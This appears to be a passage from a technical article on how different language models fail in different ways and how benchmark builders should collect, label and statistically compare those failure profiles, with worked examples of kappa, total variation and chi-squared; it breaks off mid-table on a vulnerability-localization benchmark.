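# Model-specific failure profiles in large language models, and why benchmarks should pool outputs from several models

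## What a failure profile is, and how model outputs enter a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for judging the responses. Researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, and they usually report one score per model, the share of questions it got right. Two models can get the same score but fail in different ways. Suppose that each fails 20 of 100 arithmetic word problems. In 17 of its failures, the first model sets up the calculation correctly but makes a mistake in the multiplication. The second rarely miscalculates, but in 16 of its failures it gives the right number inside a paragraph of explanation when the instructions asked for the number alone, so the scoring program marks the answer wrong.

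Both models score 80%. A developer who sees only that figure cannot tell that a firmer instruction, or a more forgiving scoring program, would rescue most of one model's failures and almost none of the other's. Nor can a reader tell what the test measured, since the lost marks reflect arithmetic in one case and obedience to a format in the other. Real models show the same contrast: *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) put every failure of the model Qwen2.5-3B down to a wrong number, and nearly every failure of OLMoE-7B down to extra text around the answer. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, looked at three benchmarks with a reputation for demanding reasoning and found that about 44% of the errors on them had little to do with it. Models had miscalculated, miscounted or left out a required part of the answer. (Whether a miscount is a lapse of reasoning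 is open to argument, which is one reason to publish the categories.)

An *item* is one question, prompt or task in a benchmark. A model's *failure rate* is the share of items on which its output is wrong or unacceptable, which is 20% for both models in this example. A *failure type* is a category in a fixed list of ways to fail. The list by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues has 17 types, including computation errors, misreadings of the task and breaches of the required format. A *failure profile* is the distribution of one model's failures over such a list. For the model that makes multiplication errors, 85% of failures are calculation errors and 15% are everything else. Some papers call the profile a signature or a fingerprint. It doesn't include the failure rate, so a model that fails 5 items and a model that fails 500 can have the same profile, although 5 failures are too few to estimate a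 profile well.

A model's failure profile also depends on the task and the set-up. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine models for answers in JSON, a machine-readable text format, under rules about the form and length of each field. Three of the models failed at similar rates, between 13.6% and 16.0% of attempts, but each had a different most common type of failure. For one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 18 of 28 failures were texts that exceeded a length limit. When Verma checked the same stored outputs against looser limits, all 18 passed. Of the 10 remaining failures, 7 were badly formed identifiers, so the profile changed from mostly length errors to mostly identifier errors.

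### Three questions about a pair of models

A profile counts failures by type and contains nothing about which items they fell on. That is the business of *error overlap*, the extent to which two models fail on the same items, whatever the failure type. A common measure, which *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) applies to models that classify documents, divides the number of items that both models got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. With $E_a$ and $E_b$ for the two sets of failed items,

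$$J_{ab} = \frac{|E_a \cap E_b|}{|E_a \cup E_b|}.$$

The overlap is 0 when the models never fail on the same item and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. Some overlap happens by chance. Two unrelated models that each fail 20 of 100 items will both fail about 4 of the 36 items that at least one of them fails, an overlap of 0.11.

Two models can misclassify exactly the same items and still make different mistakes, since they may choose different wrong labels. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) therefore separately reports how often both models chose the same wrong label among the items they both misclassified.

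One can ask whether two models make the same types of error in the same proportions, whether they fail on the same items, and whether they give the same wrong answers on those items. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one, and an invented example shows how much their answers can differ. Four models take a four-item multiple-choice test and write out their working, so that a reader can see the cause of each wrong choice.

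| Item | Correct option | Model W | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | c (miscalculates) | correct | d (miscalculates) | c (misreads) |
| 2 | a | d (miscalculates) | correct | b (miscalculates) | d (misreads) |
| 3 | d | correct | a (miscalculates) | correct | correct |
| 4 | c | correct | b (miscalculates) | correct | correct |

Every model fails half the items. W and X have identical profiles, all miscalculation, but fail on entirely different items. W and Y have identical profiles and fail on the same items, so their overlap is 1, but they never choose the same wrong option. W and Z fail on the same items and choose the same wrong options, but their profiles have nothing in common because W miscalculates where Z misreads the question. This last case can easily occur on multiple-choice tests because there are few wrong options and several kinds of mistake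 can lead to each.

Shared wrong answers matter most to someone who combines answers by majority vote. On item 1, W and Z give the same wrong answer and together outvote a third model that answers correctly, while W and Y give different wrong answers and only split the vote. Measures of overlap can miss this difference. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency, a popular measure of whether two models are right and wrong on the same items, gives a perfect score to two models that are always wrong, even if they are wrong in different ways. For someone testing an error-detecting program, the profile matters more, because the test should contain the kinds of mistake that the program will encounter.

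Published results can look contradictory when readers confuse these questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models with similar scores as graders shared only 16% to 21% of their errors. Both results can be true because the first concerns which wrong answer the models chose on items they had both failed, while the second concerns which items they failed.

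### How model outputs become part of a benchmark

Failure profiles matter not only to people who choose or repair models but also to benchmark builders, because benchmarks are now made partly from model outputs. Builders use these outputs in three ways.

The most direct way to use model outputs in a benchmark is as material for something else to judge. A *verifier* is a model or program that checks another model's output for errors, and testing one requires outputs whose errors are already known. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions to 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions step by step. The benchmark has 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, 780 of them wrong, and a verifier scores well if its marks match the experts'. The three models that wrote the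 solutions are the benchmark's *source models*, the models whose outputs serve as its material.

Tests of reward models work on the same principle. A reward model gives responses a numerical score, which developers then use to train other models. In *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), most items set one good response beside three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest. The 1,865 prompts come with responses from 20 models, plus some by human writers. Tests of hallucination detectors, programs that flag false or unsupported statements, also need text with known faults.

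These faults arise in different ways. The mistakes in *Hard2Verify* are *natural errors*, which the models made while attempting the task. An *injected error* is one that a model was told to make. For example, some of the inaccurate responses in *RewardBench 2* came from models instructed to make subtle factual mistakes. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of hallucination detection, describes a method between these two, in which the builder sets up the task so that the model errs without being told to, for example by withholding the document that contains the answer.

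Model outputs can also determine which items a benchmark keeps. MMLU-Pro is a harder descendant of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Its builders tested the candidate questions on eight models and removed those that more than half of the models answered correctly (Li, 2026, *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*). The eight models formed a *filter panel*. The benchmark contains none of their outputs, but their failures affected which questions it includes. Suppose a panel has four models and an item is kept when fewer than half of them solve it. If exactly one of the first three models solves an item, the item stays only if the fourth fails. More generally, when one model's result decides whether items stay, the benchmark keeps the ones that model got wrong.

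In the remaining use, a model writes the items. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 passages per language pair, in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and had all three models translate them. When an independent program graded the translations, each model on average ranked somewhat better on its own passages than on the other models' passages. When the model that wrote the passages also graded the translations, it ranked itself first. Their evidence suggests that this bias arises partly because a model that writes a passage together with its translation tends to avoid text it translates badly. As a result, the test leaves out the failures that model is most likely to make.

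That bias does not always appear. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of how well models interpret the version rules of software packages, drew items from several developers' models and found that no model did significantly better on items from its own developer. Gemini scored about 14 points lower on such items. The answer key came from two software implementations, not from a model, which removes one route for favoritism. But each developer's models supplied only 60 items, and a 10-point advantage for GPT-4.1 was not statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

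### Whose failures, and what "unbiased" means

A benchmark for verifiers measures how well they catch the failures of its source models, the models whose outputs it contains, and the choice of source models can change the result a lot. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematical solutions by various other models. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The paper attributes the drop to the surface mistakes of weak models, such as self-contradictions, which are easy to catch. The similarity between the verifier and the stronger source model may also contribute, since both are Qwen models.

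Now suppose that a builder mixes the two sources. If a share $w_m$ of the wrong solutions comes from source model $m$, and the verifier rejects a share $r_m$ of that model's wrong solutions, its overall rejection rate is

$$R = \sum_m w_m r_m.$$

When the Llama model produces nine in ten of the wrong solutions, the verifier catches 63% of all the wrong solutions. It catches 42.5% when the two models contribute equally, and 22% when the Qwen model produces nine in ten. The verifier is the same in all three cases. Each figure is correct for its own mixture of solutions but would mislead someone who runs the verifier on a different one.

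The word "unbiased" therefore has a definite meaning only for a named population of models and tasks. A benchmark is unbiased for that population if its scores match, apart from chance variation, the scores one would get on the whole population. Belikova and Rykov warn that collections of deliberately provoked hallucinations "should not be treated as unbiased task data". The method of provocation makes some failure types far more common than they are in ordinary use.

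Li asks that claims about rankings likewise name both the population and the metric. His example is a test of programs that predict missing links in WordNet, a database of English word senses. The benchmark covers 41,105 of the 112,199 entries in the population he defines. By one standard metric, a program called DistMult beats one called ConvE on the benchmark but loses to it when the candidate answers are drawn from all the entries. By another standard metric, DistMult leads both times. This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of programs, so changing the population does not necessarily change a ranking, but the benchmark scores alone would not have shown which pair would reverse.

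A failure profile should name the tasks as well as the models. Claude Sonnet 5 failed about 21% of the time on both question sets that Verma gave it. Wrapping the answer in formatting marks that the program could not read accounted for 81% of its failures on general-knowledge questions, but only 25% on financial questions. A collection of Sonnet 5's errors from one set would therefore misrepresent its errors on the other.

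Pandit and colleagues chose their three source models to approximate the responses that verifiers will face in frontier mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the 200 solutions, and only 4 of those are free of error, so 68 of the faulty solutions come from that one model. Within a year, *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect, was comparing newer models: Gemini 3.7, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. A verifier's score on the older models' mistakes applies to these models only to the extent that they still fail in the same ways.

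## Collecting and labelling failures so that models can be compared

A model's failure profile changes with the task and the set-up, so researchers comparing models have to give each one the same items, prompt and tools, and the same output limit in tokens (words and fragments of words).

Each model should also attempt each item several times, because most models choose their words partly at random and a single attempt may contain an unusual mistake. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) recorded failed attempts at 3,912 medical questions. On 89.8% of the questions, all the failures were of one type, which suggests that the type of failure is fairly stable across attempts. Extra attempts do not replace extra items, however. The 2,316 outputs that Beesetty (2026) collected from twelve models in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* come from only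 eight kinds of word problem, with the numbers and the language changed.

The researcher keeps the full outputs and records, in order, whether the model finished its answer, whether the answer is correct and, if it is wrong, the type of failure. Correctness has to be checked before the type of failure is labelled because automatic scoring often rejects correct answers. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, had three language models recheck 164 answers to mathematics questions that a program had not accepted, and all three judged 118 of them correct. A labeller who trusted the program would have had to find a mistake in each of those 118. Open questions have the same problem. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalRiddles*, found that exact matching missed about 47% of the correct answers to riddles in 51 languages.

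Any recheck must cover all the models equally. The program scored the DeepSeek models that Yang and Hou tested 7.9 points below the Qwen models in mathematics. After the recheck, the DeepSeek models were 6.9 points ahead. But the recheck covered 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected outputs and only 24 of Qwen's 77, so we can't tell from either figure which group is more accurate.

The labeller should not know which model wrote an output. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), texts by Claude got a preference score of 60% when correctly labelled but 18% when labelled as Gemini's. The ten models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gave higher scores to material labelled as their own and lower scores to material labelled as another's, regardless of its actual source.

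Hiding the names does not remove all of the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges that could not see the names still favored their own medical answers, probably because they responded to familiar style and formatting. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models of their own family. These studies measured scores and preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about failure types. There is a more direct reason for concern in Beesetty's study, where the labeller, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the twelve models under test. It found signs of more than one failure type in only 11% of its own failures, against 31% to 72% for the other models. Either its mistakes are unusually clear-cut or it labelled them more leniently, and the study cannot show which. Using a labeller from a family outside the comparison avoids this doubt.

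### Programs, people and language models as labellers

A program can detect any failure that has a definite test, such as an unfinished output, a missing field, a text over the length limit, or code that fails its tests. Verma's study of structured output used such checks. They cost almost nothing per output, they give the same label every time, and the researcher can rerun them on stored outputs when a rule changes. But a program that compares final answers cannot tell a misread question from a miscalculation if both lead to the same wrong number. Its rules can also be too strict. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On one, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the program required an exact match and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with the right answer.

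People can read a model's working and judge where it went wrong, and experts can spot errors that need knowledge of the field, but this is slow. For *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), five law students sorted 480 outputs on Vietnamese legal texts into nine error types. Two students labelled each output, and the group then met to settle disagreements. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts identified the decisive error in each failure of systems that combine several models. They first labelled alone, then discussed the cases they were unsure of, and finally checked one another's work. People make mistakes mainly where the categories leave room for interpretation. Nguyen's native speakers, for example, often disagreed on whether a wrong answer was "hallucinated" or named the wrong entity in the right category.

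A language model can also read the working, and it can label thousands of failures in an afternoon, but it is less dependable on fine distinctions. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models sometimes recognized broad categories but struggled to trace an error to a particular turn in a debate and decide whether a later turn had repaired it. Models can also miss failures altogether, and may do so more often for some source models than for others. Nguyen and colleagues' two judges did not see model names, yet they both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that native speakers had rejected. Failures missed in this way never get a type label. A second judge helps only partly, since the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

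### How far labellers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which the two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

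Beesetty's study, for example, examines a failure type called Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a required part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of eleven languages each judged whether 142 wrong answers showed this failure.

| | Person: yes | Person: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 38 | 56 |
| Model: no | 14 | 34 |

The model and the people agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, so $p_o = 0.507$. The model labelled 66.2% of the answers "yes" and the people labelled 36.6% "yes", which gives $p_e = 0.662 \times 0.366 + 0.338 \times 0.634 = 0.457$ and a kappa of 0.093. The same labellers reached a kappa of 0.932 on whether answers were correct.

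The category does not seem too vague to use, because when a second group of native speakers labelled the same answers, the two groups agreed at 0.659 on the 121 answers where both gave a definite label. Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions that the people had received, and its agreement with the second group rose to 0.636. The original prompt had defined the category more broadly, given no example and told the model to look for every category of failure in every output. The experiment does not show which difference mattered most, but it does show that a labelling prompt needs testing against human labels before anyone uses it to compare models. Two people should label the test sample, because one person's labels cannot show whether low agreement comes from the prompt or the category.

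Other studies report agreement on failure types ranging from weak to strong. *AlphaDiana* (2026) labelled AI agents' work on reasoning tasks, and *CritICL* (2026) labelled small models' mistakes.

| Study | Labels | Kappa, two people | Kappa, person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CritICL* | Reasoning failures | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Beesetty | One type, yes or no | 0.66 | 0.07–0.09; 0.54–0.64 with the people's instructions |
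| *AlphaDiana* | 17 types, several allowed | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 13 response types | 0.41 | 0.38–0.52 |

When people agree only moderately on how to label failures, a model that matches them is still an imprecise labeller. An overall agreement figure can also hide failure types on which labellers almost never agree. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people reached a kappa of 0.906, while two model labellers gave the same label to 71.3% of 600 outputs. The models' agreement was 90.3% for outputs without a failure and zero for "confidence snowballing", in which an early error spreads unnoticed through the rest of the answer. If a failure profile is charted, the bar for such a type should carry a warning.

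Kappa is hard to interpret when one label dominates. Suppose two labellers each flag 5 of 100 steps as faulty but never the same step. They agree on 90 steps but would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts marked nearly everything as correct, and their overall kappa was only 0.067. It is sensible to publish the raw agreement and the counts for each failure type alongside kappa.

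### The list of types and the number of labels

A researcher can take the list of failure types from earlier work or derive it from the failures collected. Reusing an earlier list lets readers compare profiles across studies and years, but new kinds of failure end up in ill-fitting categories or under "other". When Nguyen's native speakers sorted wrong answers into types, they put about 12% under "other".

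A derived list fits the data better, but each run may produce different categories, and profiles built on different lists are not comparable. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes one way to make a derived list more reliable. Four language models label a few outputs that were not used to draft the list. If their average kappa is below 0.75, the procedure merges, adds or renames categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. High agreement shows that models can apply the list consistently, but not that people would apply it in the same way. For comparing models, the best compromise is probably to derive the list once from all the models' failures and then keep it fixed. A list drawn from one model's failures may lack categories for the others' failures.

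A model may misread a question and then miscalculate. If the labeller must choose a single type, the rule for choosing can determine the profile. Beesetty's labeller found signs of more than one type in 50.1% of failures, and a program then assigned the first type that matched. When the program tested for Compositional Collapse first, that was the most common type for each of the twelve models. When it tested first for "reasoning drift", in which a later step goes wrong and spoils the rest, drift was the most common for eleven. Across all possible orders, Collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, even though the underlying labels were the same.

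Allowing several labels per failure removes the problem. The researcher then reports the proportion of a model's failures that carry each label, and these proportions add up to more than 100%.

The "first major error" rule is another solution. The labeller reads the answer from the start and records the first mistake that led to the wrong result, because later steps usually inherit it. This gives a reason for choosing one label over another, but it undercounts mistakes that tend to come late. If a model misreads the question and then miscalculates, only the misreading is recorded in its profile. If its developer fixes the misreading, calculation errors that were missing from the profile may remain.

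### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

ErrorMap, a method developed by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, gives each failure one label from a derived list, based on the first major error. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, assigns the labels.

In the first stage, the labeller receives a question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The prompt does not name the model that failed. The correct answers help most when the reference is only a number or a letter, because they show the steps leading to it. The labeller lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passage. It then identifies the first major error and gives it a short title in its own words.

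One question, for instance, is to find all positive integers that satisfy $a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = 2001$. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three orderings but gave only one as its final answer, and the labeller titled the failure "Incomplete solution set".

The second stage groups thousands of such titles into categories. The model reads a batch of up to 500 titles, with a count of how often each occurs, and proposes and describes at most 25 categories. It revises the list as it reads further batches, then checks the result for overlaps and assigns every title to the category that fits best. Because the assignment is based on the titles, a wrong diagnosis in the first stage carries through to the profile. Repeating the process within a category can divide it further.

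Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, code and software tool use. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, 7,049 in all, and the work took about three hours. They call the resulting list of 17 categories ErrorAtlas. Other users can keep this list and only diagnose their own models' failures and assign them to its categories.

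The most common failure was leaving out something the task required. It made up 15.6% of the sample and occurred in 82 of the 83 models. The next most common were misinterpretations of the task (11.5%) and errors in logical reasoning (9.1%). Each model's share of the sample is proportional to its number of failures, so weak models contribute more to these figures than strong ones.

The profiles also differed between models. On one group of five datasets, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the most failures from incomplete content and the fewest from formatting, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to make logical errors and Mixtral 8x22B tended to miscalculate. On MMLU-Pro, with a separate list of five categories, GPT-4o made proportionally more reasoning errors and fewer factual errors than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The gap between the best and worst of three models was statistically significant in four of the five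 categories. Comparing the two extremes makes a significant result more likely, but all four p-values were below 0.003, so chance is unlikely to explain most of these gaps.

Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer calculation errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but this difference is hard to interpret because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared numbers of errors, and Pro made fewer errors overall. Pro could therefore have made fewer calculation errors even if the two models had identical failure profiles.

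The labels have had only moderate testing. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted about 91% of the individual diagnoses. When it had to choose between the assigned category and a random one, it chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This second test is easy, because a random category is rarely one that a labeller would confuse with the right one. About 95% of the failures fitted one of the 17 categories.

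In a manual check of 100 examples, rewording the diagnosis prompt produced titles that named a different error in 25% of cases. Another 30% of the titles differed only in how specific they were, and 45% still expressed the same idea. The list of categories was more stable than the individual diagnoses, since a new run with a larger sample and a reworded prompt matched 88% of it. ErrorAtlas is therefore better evidence for which kinds of failure exist, and for large differences between models, than for the cause of any particular failure.

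### How the set-up can pass for a model's character

Even accurate labels can mislead if the test conditions caused the failures. Yang and Hou gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models 150 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 150 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. All five models had the same limit of 2,048 tokens and gave their final answer after their reasoning, so a model that reached the limit while still reasoning gave no answer.

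| Models | Questions | Limit in tokens | Outputs cut off before the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mathematics | 2,048 | 49 of 450 |
| Qwen | Science | 2,048 | 0 of 450 |
| DeepSeek | Mathematics | 2,048 | 5 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | Mathematics | 8,192 | 0 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | Science | 2,048 | 0 of 300 |

By the program's scoring, cut-off answers make up 64% of the Qwen models' failures in mathematics but only 7% of the DeepSeek models'. This pattern disappears on the science questions, which suggests that it is not a lasting trait of the Qwen models. The token limit also affects the number and type of failures. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models finished all five answers that they had previously left incomplete, getting three right and two wrong. Five cases are few, and Yang and Hou did not run the Qwen models on mathematics at the larger limit, so nobody knows how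 many of those models' 49 cut-off answers would have been correct with more tokens.

Identical settings can put some models at a disadvantage. One benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues cut off every model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so its output ended before it gave an answer. Fixing the set-up raised its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark limited answers to five tokens, below the minimum that GPT-5.4's hosting service accepted, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

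The wording of the prompt can have similar effects. In one benchmark, the prompt contained a placeholder to show where the answer should go. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, two other models mostly returned nothing, a fourth continued the instructions, and the remaining six handled it correctly. The four failing models all gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder. A labeller would have recorded different failure types for these models, although the placeholder caused them all. Checking each model's raw outputs in a short trial run would catch most such faults. Format failures do belong in the profile when users need the format, as with the machine-readable answers that Verma tested.

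Wrong answer keys are another problem, and they affect the best models most because those models make few genuine mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42% to 48% of the errors by the five most accurate models on image-recognition benchmarks fell on images with a suspect label. Expert-written tests also contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of 350 advanced mathematics problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Mistakes also spread because benchmark builders reuse older questions and their answer keys, a pattern that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found in several benchmarks.

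Beesetty traced one such mistake through to the failure labels. A word problem asked what share of a group of puppies had spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the words giving 702 of the 900 puppies spots. The answer key was still 89%, although the translated text supported 11%. All twelve models scored zero on the affected items in both languages. Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed Compositional Collapse in 27 of the 32 outputs that people also reviewed, while the two groups of native speakers saw it in 4 and 8. Without the human review, the translation error would have appeared in the profiles as a reasoning weakness shared by all twelve models.

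## Comparing failure profiles, and what comparisons have found

Suppose a labeller has sorted 100 failures from model A and 100 from model B, all on the same benchmark, into three types.

| Model | Calculation | Misreading | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| B | 30 | 25 | 45 | 100 |

The profiles look different, but some difference would appear even between two samples from the same model. The chi-squared test estimates how easily chance could produce a difference this large. If the two models really had the same profile, the best estimate of it would come from pooling all 200 failures, of which 45% are calculation errors, 25% misreadings and 30% format errors. Each model should then have about 45, 25 and 30 failures of the three types. For every cell of the table, the test takes the gap between the observed count $O$ and this expected count $E$, squares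 it and divides by $E$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = \frac{15^2}{45} + \frac{15^2}{45} + \frac{15^2}{30} + \frac{15^2}{30} = 25.$$

The misreadings add nothing to the chi-squared statistic because both models have 25 of them. The test has two degrees of freedom because two of the counts determine the other four once the totals are fixed. If the profiles were the same, a chi-squared statistic of 25 or more would occur about four times in a million.

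The chi-squared statistic grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, so a large value can come from a small difference. With 20 failures per model in the same proportions, the statistic would be 5, and chance would produce a value that high about 8% of the time. With 1,000 failures per model, it would be 250. A comparison therefore also needs a measure of the difference's size that does not grow with the sample.

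The simplest is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares. With $p_i$ and $q_i$ for the shares of type $i$ in the two profiles,

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \frac{0.30 + 0 + 0.30}{2} = 0.30.$$

This means 30 of A's 100 failures would have to change type, from calculation to format, to match B's profile. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no types in common.

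Many papers use the Jensen-Shannon distance instead. It compares each profile with the average of the two, $m = (0.45, 0.25, 0.30)$, using

$$D(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i}.$$

This gives 0.099 for A and 0.088 for B, with a mean of 0.093. Learning only the type of a failure picked at random from the 200 therefore gives, on average, 0.093 bits of information about which model wrote it, where 1 bit would identify the model. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the mean, about 0.31. It also ranges from 0 to 1, but it responds more strongly to rare types. For example, a type that rises from 0% to 10% of failures adds more to the distance than one that rises from 40% to 50%. Papers use different logarithm bases, and some leave out the square root, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

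All three statistics compare shares of failures, so they avoid the problem with the raw error counts in the ErrorMap comparison of two Gemini models.

### How much difference chance can produce

The chi-squared test assumes that the 200 failures are independent, which they rarely are. If each model attempted 20 hard items five times, a single ambiguous question could produce five misreadings. The study of medical questions described earlier found that failures on the same question are usually of the same type.

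The remedy is to resample whole items. The researcher draws items at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Each drawn item includes every attempt that both models made at it, and an item drawn twice counts twice. The researcher then recalculates the distance, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Verma used 2,000 resamples in the study of structured output, where a failed attempt triggered up to three more attempts at the same task. This interval indicates how far the figures might shift with other questions of the same kind, but not with questions of a different kind.

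A distance can't be negative, so chance differences push it up and never cancel out. Two sets of 100 failures drawn from the pooled profile in the example would differ by about 0.08 in total variation on average. With 10 failures in each set, the average would be about 0.25, close to the 0.30 that separates A from B. It therefore makes sense to start by running each model twice on the same items and measuring the distance between its two runs. A distance of 0.30 between A and B needs an explanation if A's runs differ by 0.08, but not if they differ by 0.25.

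Small samples are mostly a problem with strong models. A model that fails half the time yields 100 failures from 200 items, while one that fails 5% of the time needs 2,000 items to yield as many. The intervals for Verma's nine models show this effect. In the table, "code marks" are formatting marks that some models put around an answer and that the program could not read.

| Model | Failures | Failure rate | Most common type | Share of failures | 95% interval |
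|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 878 | 66.1% | Code marks | 72.9% | 70.4–75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67 | 21.4% | Code marks | 61.2% | 49.3–71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 16.0% | Format description returned | 72.5% | 58.8–87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 15.7% | Text too long | 64.3% | 48.1–80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33 | 13.6% | Bad identifier | 66.7% | 45.7–83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 5.3% | Bad identifier | 85.7% | 64.3–100% |
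| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 4.9% | Text too long | 76.9% | 53.8–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 4.1% | Bad identifier | 72.7% | 44.4–100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 3.5% | Bad identifier | 88.9% | 62.5–100% |

Haiku's interval is 5 percentage points wide and Opus's is 46. Opus had only 13 failures, 10 of them texts over the length limit, so such texts could plausibly make up anywhere from half of its failures to nearly all of them. The table also shows that pooling can hide differences between models. Haiku produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, so code marks account for 60.5% of the total even though Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 never made that mistake.

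### Models with similar scores and different failures

The three models in the middle of the table failed at nearly the same rate on the same questions, under the same rules and with the same temperature (the setting that controls randomness). GPT-4o mostly returned the description of the required format in place of an answer that followed it. Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote too much. GPT-4o mini mostly produced identifiers that broke the naming rules, which required a lower-case letter at the start and no more than 31 characters. (A GPT-5.6 model broke the same rule when it named a building by its address, "888_7th_avenue".)

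Verma's counts give a total variation distance of 0.73 between GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.6, 0.69 between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini, and 0.53 between the two GPT models. With only 28 to 40 failures per model, samples from a single profile would typically differ by less than 0.2, so these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

A much larger study found the same pattern in a different kind of work. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 tasks. In each task, the model received a general description of a type of security weakness and had to find the files that contained it in an unfamiliar software project. Each model attempted every task three times, with a limit of 15 search and reading commands. The correct files were those that the developers had changed when they fixed the weakness. Any answer other than the exact set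 of files counted as a failure, and a program classified each failure by the number of commands used and the files submitted.

The table shows five of the ten models for which Priyanshu and colleagues published a breakdown. It merges some of the researchers' categories and gives figures as percentages of all attempts.

| Model | Exact answer | Quit within 3 commands | Quit after 4–12 | Used 13 or more, no answer | No correct file | Some correct files |
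|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 48.2 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 66.2 | 16.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 26.9 | 45.8 | 21.9 |
| CodeScout-14B | 2.7 | 5.1 | 52.0 | 1.8 | 34.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 75.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 1.6 |

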